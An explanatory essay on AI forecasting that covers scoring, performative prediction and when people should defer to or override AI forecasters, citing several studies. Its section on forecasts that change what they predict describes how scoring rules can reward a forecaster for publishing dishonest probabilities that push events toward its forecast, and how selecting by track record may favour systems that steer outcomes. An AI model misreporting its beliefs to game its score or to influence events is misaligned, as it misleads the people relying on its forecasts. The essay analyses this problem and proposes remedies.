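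The institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay the game many times to measure the decision's effect directly. Games are easier to predict than the real world. The researchers hope the difference in difficulty between ordinary and causal questions is similar in both, but nobody has shown this yet.

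Forecasts many years ahead are hard to check because the wait is so long. Ten-year forecasts made today can't be scored until 2036, when the system that made them will be long obsolete. There is a study of people's 25-year forecasts, but it provides no direct evidence about AI. Researchers could train a model only on old text and ask it about the decades that followed, but it would be a poor stand-in for a current model, as Zhang and Stadie point out about such models in general.

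Forecasts of AI progress are a special case because they have a track record, and it is poor. According to Astral Codex Ten, both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress. One example is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year.

One reading of this record is that AI capabilities tend to advance together, so dozens of wrong forecasts may amount to a single piece of bad luck. The other is that the outside view, the forecasters' usual starting point, fails in a field that changes so fast. Too few independent periods have passed to decide between them. The experts say that telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't help, because the forecaster raises all its probabilities without working out what rapid progress would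 imply.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

All the scoring so far assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the event it predicts. But publishing a widely read forecast about share prices or a bank's survival may well change the probability of the event. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this "performative prediction" in a 2020 paper.

Suppose that publishing a probability p that a bank will fail makes the actual probability 0.1 + 0.8p, because worried customers withdraw their money. A forecast of 20% makes the actual probability 26%. If the forecaster corrects the forecast to 26%, the actual probability rises to 30.8%. Further corrections move both numbers toward 50%, the only forecast that matches the probability it produces.

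The expected Brier score is 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p), which gives:

| Published forecast | Resulting probability of failure | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.196 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.196 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only honest forecast, 50%, gets the worst expected score. Announcing 0% or 100% scores much better because it pushes the outcome towards certainty, and the score is the same whether the bank is saved or ruined. The logarithmic score, where lower is better, has a similar problem. A forecast of exactly 100% would never score well, but announcing 96% gives an expected score of 0.46, compared with 0.69 for the honest 50%.

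If an operator keeps whichever version of a system has the best record, and its published forecasts affect events, the operator will tend to select versions that steer events toward what they forecast, even if nobody intends this. A good track record would then be evidence of influence as well as of foresight.

The incentive to misreport is much weaker when forecasts have little influence on the outcome. If a forecast of p made the actual probability 0.2 + 0.1p, the honest forecast would be 22.2%, and 18.8% would get the best expected Brier score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) derives general limits on how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the forecaster's real belief.

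They also show that a different scoring rule can fix most of the problem for yes/no questions. If a forecast's influence is bounded, some rules make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designer likes. For example, one rule pays e^(kp)(1 + k(x − p)) points, where p is the forecast probability, x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the designer chooses the number k. In the bank example, the best forecast under this rule is 0.5 + 4/k. With k = 100, the forecaster would say 54%, and the actual probability would be 53.2%.

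With k = 100, this rule penalizes a small error in a forecast near 50% about 10¹⁷ times as heavily as the same error near 10%, so the forecaster would have practically no reason to be careful about unlikely events. For questions with more than two possible outcomes, such as an election with three candidates, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one.

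An operator could instead withhold a random tenth of the forecasts until the events are over, and score only those. A forecast that nobody sees can't influence anything, so the usual scoring rules reward honesty again, provided that the system can't predict which forecasts the operator will publish. But the operator would need ten times as many questions for the same number of scores, 8,100 instead of 810. The system would also learn to predict what happens when nobody reads its forecast, which in the bank example could be quite different from what happens after publication.

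Another approach is to build forecasters that choose the best report while treating the event's probability as unaffected by their forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this leads to honest forecasts. It is hard to confirm that a system works this way, though, because its past scores alone may not show whether it does.

More than one forecast may also be honest. Suppose a bank's customers stay calm if the published probability of failure is below 50%, and the bank then has a 5% chance of failing. Otherwise they panic, and the chance of failure rises to 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be accurate once published. Their expected Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.0099, and lower is better, so an honest system that chose between them by score would publish 99% and set off the panic.

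## When to rely on the machine and when to override it

A factory manager has ordered parts from a supplier, and an AI forecaster gives a 20% chance that they will arrive late. She has just heard from a friend that the supplier has cancelled its night shift. She can accept the 20% or replace it with her own number. The better choice depends on what information each has that the other lacks, and on which of them uses evidence better.

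### Two reasons to defer

*Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of expert. A "database expert" deserves trust because she has more evidence than you do, and an "analyst expert" because she is better at judging what the evidence implies. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) shows how an expert can have one of these strengths without the other. A drunk weather forecaster may have all the data but draw the wrong conclusions from them, while a sober one may reason perfectly but not know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain.

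An AI forecaster can be an expert because it has more evidence, because it uses evidence better, or both. If it has read 212 sources and the manager has read ten, it has more evidence. If it starts from how often suppliers deliver late, it may also make better use of her ten sources than she does. A model with no search tool and poor calibration may have neither advantage.

You can also defer to an expert on only some questions. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deferring to an expert as preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of your own, like giving someone power of attorney. You might give a weather forecaster that power over decisions that depend on tomorrow's rain, but not over whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

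### The deference rule

If a trusted forecaster has all the evidence you have, you should adopt her probability. If you have evidence she lacks, Elga's rule is to adopt the probability she would give if she knew it too.

Suppose the supplier cancels its night shift before 60% of late deliveries and 10% of punctual ones, so a cancellation is six times as likely if the parts will be late. If the probability of a late delivery was 20% before the news, the odds were 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by six gives odds of 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such orders, 20 arrive late, 12 of them after a cancelled shift, and 80 arrive on time, eight of them after a cancelled shift. So 12 of the 20 orders with a cancelled shift are late.

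The system may already have had data on the cancelled night shift when the manager learned of it. If so, its 20% forecast would already account for the cancellation, and without that information the forecast would have been 4%. Raising the forecast to 60% would then count the cancellation twice and add 0.4², or 0.16, to the manager's expected Brier score. Ignoring the cancellation when the system doesn't have that information would add the same 0.16. Gallow argues in *Local and Global Deference* that if an expert deserves deference, learning what her evidence is gives you no reason to stop deferring.

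Partial overlap is probably more common. The system's data may already show that the supplier was late with other customers' orders, perhaps because of a staff shortage. Among suppliers that already look this unreliable, a cancelled shift might be only twice as common before a late delivery as before an on-time one. The odds would then rise to 0.5 and the forecast to 33%. The factor of six is right only if it holds among cases for which the system has the same data.

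The manager could ask a human adviser whether he knew about the night shift, but asking works less well with a system that has read hundreds of pages. Its list of sources shows what it opened, but a subagent may have dropped the detail before the final forecast. The system may also have used the fact indirectly, through a market price set by traders who knew it. A system that has read more is more likely to have picked up any given public fact, but it is also harder to check whether it did. The manager has a much better case for adjusting the forecast if her information never reached a public source.

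If she thinks it equally likely that the system has and hasn't used the fact, her best forecast is 40%, halfway between 20% and 60%. This adds 0.04 to her expected score in either case. Choosing 20% or 60% would add nothing if she guessed right and 0.16 if she guessed wrong, an average of 0.08.

She can often do better by rerunning the forecast with the fact included, which applies Elga's rule literally. If the forecast hardly changes, the system either already had the fact or gives it little weight, and she can ask it which. This check can mislead her, because language models often treat a repeated report as new confirmation and can change their forecasts over a single false article. If the fact is confidential, she may also not be allowed to enter it into an outside company's system.

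### Disagreement without new evidence

Sometimes the manager has no extra facts and just thinks that 20% is too low. Elga argues that you should give an equally good judge's conclusions the same weight as your own. Otherwise you could conclude that you are the better judge just by noting your disagreements and assuming that the other person made most of the mistakes.

Elga rejects the common objection that people would have to give up nearly all their views on controversial subjects because equally able people disagree about them. The problem is smaller for forecasts, because outcomes eventually show who makes more mistakes. If the system has the better record on questions like this one, the manager's final estimate should be closer to the system's than to her own initial one.

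Elga also thinks complete deference is rarely sensible. If a forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you would conclude that she had gone mad. Similarly, the New York Fed's nowcast of −143.1% growth was reason to conclude that the model had failed.

Simple deference also fails when two trusted forecasters disagree. Roussos (2020) points out in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* that nobody can adopt two different probabilities for the same event at once, and that adopting them one after the other leaves you with whichever came last. The forecasts have to be pooled instead, with allowance for shared errors.

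Roussos also says that someone who adopts a forecast should then adjust the other beliefs that depend on it. Suppose the manager thinks she has a 50% chance of losing a customer if the parts are late and a 10% chance if they aren't. With a 20% chance of a late delivery, her overall chance of losing the customer is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 18%. If the chance of a late delivery is 60%, her overall chance of losing the customer is 34%. She can take the delivery forecast from the system and still rely on her own knowledge of the customer.

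### Broken legs

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg. You should ignore the formula, because it can't take the broken leg into account.

Few facts justify changing a forecast as much as a broken leg does. To lower the probability that the professor goes out from 90% to 5%, a fact has to be about 170 times as likely if he stays at home as if he goes out. If you noticed only that he looked tired, and tiredness is twice as likely on nights when he stays in, the probability should fall only to 82%. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions.

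The best-known evidence against relying on expert judgement comes from William Grove and colleagues, who in 2000 pooled 136 studies comparing clinicians with formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly better in 33–47% of the studies, while the clinicians were clearly better in only 6–16%. The studies mostly didn't test what happens when people override a formula, so they are indirect evidence about overrides. But the clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the patient, even though an interview might have told them something the formula lacked.

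Anyone who regularly overrides a system can check whether the overrides help by recording the system's forecasts as well as their own. Suppose a manager has many times raised the forecast probability of a late delivery from 20% to 60%. Under the Brier score, that change improves the expected score only if the true probability is above 40%, the midpoint. If the delivery was late in 30% of those cases, she would have done better to leave the forecasts alone, even though 20% was too low.

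### Do doctors know something the score doesn't?

A person can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have useful information that the algorithm doesn't use. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this and applies it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine patient characteristics, such as pulse and haemoglobin. A "bad outcome" meant that the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days.

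| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with bad outcomes who were admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if the score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

Doctors made the fewest correct decisions in this table, mainly because they admitted many patients who turned out not to need admission. This was partly deliberate, because sending home someone with a dangerous bleed is a much worse mistake. The most accurate rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who had bad outcomes.

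Alur and colleagues tested whether the doctors knew anything beyond the nine characteristics by pairing patients who were identical on all nine. They then swapped the doctors' decisions at random within each pair and checked whether the decisions got worse. A swap makes a difference only if the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and exactly one of the two had a bad outcome. Of 1,000 pairs, 44 met both conditions, and in 42 of those the doctors had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome. The probability of doing that well by chance is less than one in ten billion.

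For example, the doctors may have asked about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't part of the score. So even a much better algorithm couldn't capture everything the doctors knew if it used only the same nine characteristics.

The 42-to-2 split probably overstates the doctors' private knowledge. Only an admitted patient can have an urgent procedure in hospital, so admission itself makes a bad outcome more likely to appear in the records. Alur and colleagues think this matters little, because different specialists usually decided on the procedures and the data included readmissions. For this bias to explain the whole result, about nine in ten of the bleeds treated in hospital would have had to stop without treatment, which is unlikely. More importantly, the test covers only this score. A modern system that read the patient's full medical record might already take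 the blood thinners into account.

Alur and colleagues' pairing method doesn't work well with many variables, and no two questions give an AI forecaster identical evidence, but they also describe a simpler version that pairs cases by the algorithm's own prediction. A company could pair questions to which its AI forecaster gave the same probability, and keep the pairs in which only one event happened. If its staff gave that event the higher probability in clearly more than half of these pairs, their forecasts add something to the AI's. The test doesn't show whether the staff have private information or better judgement, but the company should listen to them in either case.

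### When everyone has the same information

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared predictions by language models and people when both had almost no private information. The study used 30 US technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. The models and people predicted which projects would raise the most, before anyone knew the results. They all worked from the same 500-word summaries, with the product names removed.

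Each model compared each of the 30 projects with every other in both orders, making 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers shared the same comparisons, doing three each. Three investors with MBA training ranked all the projects on paper while on camera, so that they couldn't use AI.

A rank correlation measures how well a predicted order matches the real one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The best investor scored 0.45, the worst 0.04, and the managers' pooled ranking 0.19. The model ordered 79% of pairs correctly, compared with 67% for the best investor and 56% for the managers.

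The model's lead over the managers is statistically clear (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Three investors, all MBA students or recent graduates, can't represent the best human judges. The managers did well at picking winners. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. Several models scored about as well as the managers on this measure. The measure depends heavily on a few projects, since one of the 30 raised more than a third of all the money.

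Averaging the best investor's ranking with the best model's lowered the correlation from the model's 0.74 to 0.67. This alone doesn't show that the investor had nothing to add, because an equal average can do worse than its better source. If the combined ranking behaves like a simple average, the correlations for the investor, the model and the combination imply that the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.58 with each other. The best weighting would then give the investor only about 5% of the weight and leave the combined correlation at 0.74. With 30 projects this is a very rough estimate, but it suggests that the investor added almost nothing to the model's ranking.

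The deference rule predicts this result for a person who has no private evidence and is a worse judge. The result doesn't show what would happen if an investor had met the founders. The model's advantage may also have come partly from its training text, which described many earlier products and how buyers reacted to them.

Csaszar and colleagues conclude that, for a task like this one, choosing the single best model beats simple averaging or voting. But a user has to choose the model before seeing the results. In a second test on 26 other projects, the models' accuracy rankings correlated at only 0.54 with their rankings in the first test. General benchmarks were also an unreliable guide, since the Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI systems despite being among the strongest on most common tests. A combination of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini scored 0.77, slightly better than either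 alone, though the gain could easily be due to chance.

### Do people forecast better with AI help?

Csaszar and colleagues averaged forecasts that people and models had made separately. Results can differ when people consult a model while forecasting. In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave some of 991 participants an AI assistant to consult on forecasting questions. Those participants' forecasts were 24–28% more accurate than those of a control group, whose weaker model gave no forecasts. Even an assistant told to be overconfident and ignore base rates helped, so some of the benefit may have come from talking the question through.

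The two results are compatible because they make different comparisons. Schoenegger and colleagues showed that people with AI did better than people without it, while the Michigan study compared people with AI to the AI alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people with AI usually did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. As AI forecasters improve, adding human judgement is likely to reduce accuracy on more tasks, unless the person has private information.

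Newer studies with language models have also had mixed results. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic decision, but didn't necessarily make their predictions more accurate, especially under time pressure. They also cite work by Camuffo and colleagues showing that an AI tool's design affects whether people examine its advice critically or hand over the task.

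### Too little trust and too much

People don't always give advice the weight it deserves. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. In later experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

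Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. They measured how far people moved towards a piece of advice. For example, someone who starts at 40%, receives advice of 20% and settles on 30% has moved halfway. People moved further when they believed the same advice came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts moved less than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

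Whether people had watched the algorithm make mistakes may partly explain the difference. That would be a serious problem for probability forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated system appears to make mistakes. If such a system gives each of ten independent events an 80% chance, there is an 89% chance that at least one won't happen. Someone who gives up on a system after its first apparent miss will therefore give up on good systems too.

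### What to ask of a forecast

A decision-maker can't tell from a bare probability whether she has anything to add. Telling the Future argues that decision-makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely.

A forecaster deciding whether to override the machine should first check its sources for facts she already knows and for predictions from other forecasters. For example, if a system gives a 63% chance of a Fed rate rise in January and one of its sources is Polymarket, a similar estimate on Polymarket is not independent support for that forecast.

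She also needs to know the date of the newest evidence the forecast used. If the forecast was made before November's job figures came out, she can adjust it for them or run it again.

The system's record matters most when it covers similar questions over a similar horizon. A good average score on elections and football is weak evidence of skill at forecasting interest rates. Roussos notes that deferring to a forecaster means treating her as calibrated. If the system's record shows that it is poorly calibrated, the user should correct its probabilities before taking their own information into account.

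Finally, she should ask what would change the forecast. For the January decision, she could ask for one probability if the Fed raises its rate by a quarter of a point in December and another if it raises it by half a point. Csaszar and colleagues count a model's written reasons as an advantage over gut feeling because coworkers can inspect and debate them. But those reasons may not be what produced the number. Changing one fact and rerunning the forecast shows more directly whether that fact affects the result. If the January forecast stays the same when she changes the December decision, she has good reason to rely on it less.
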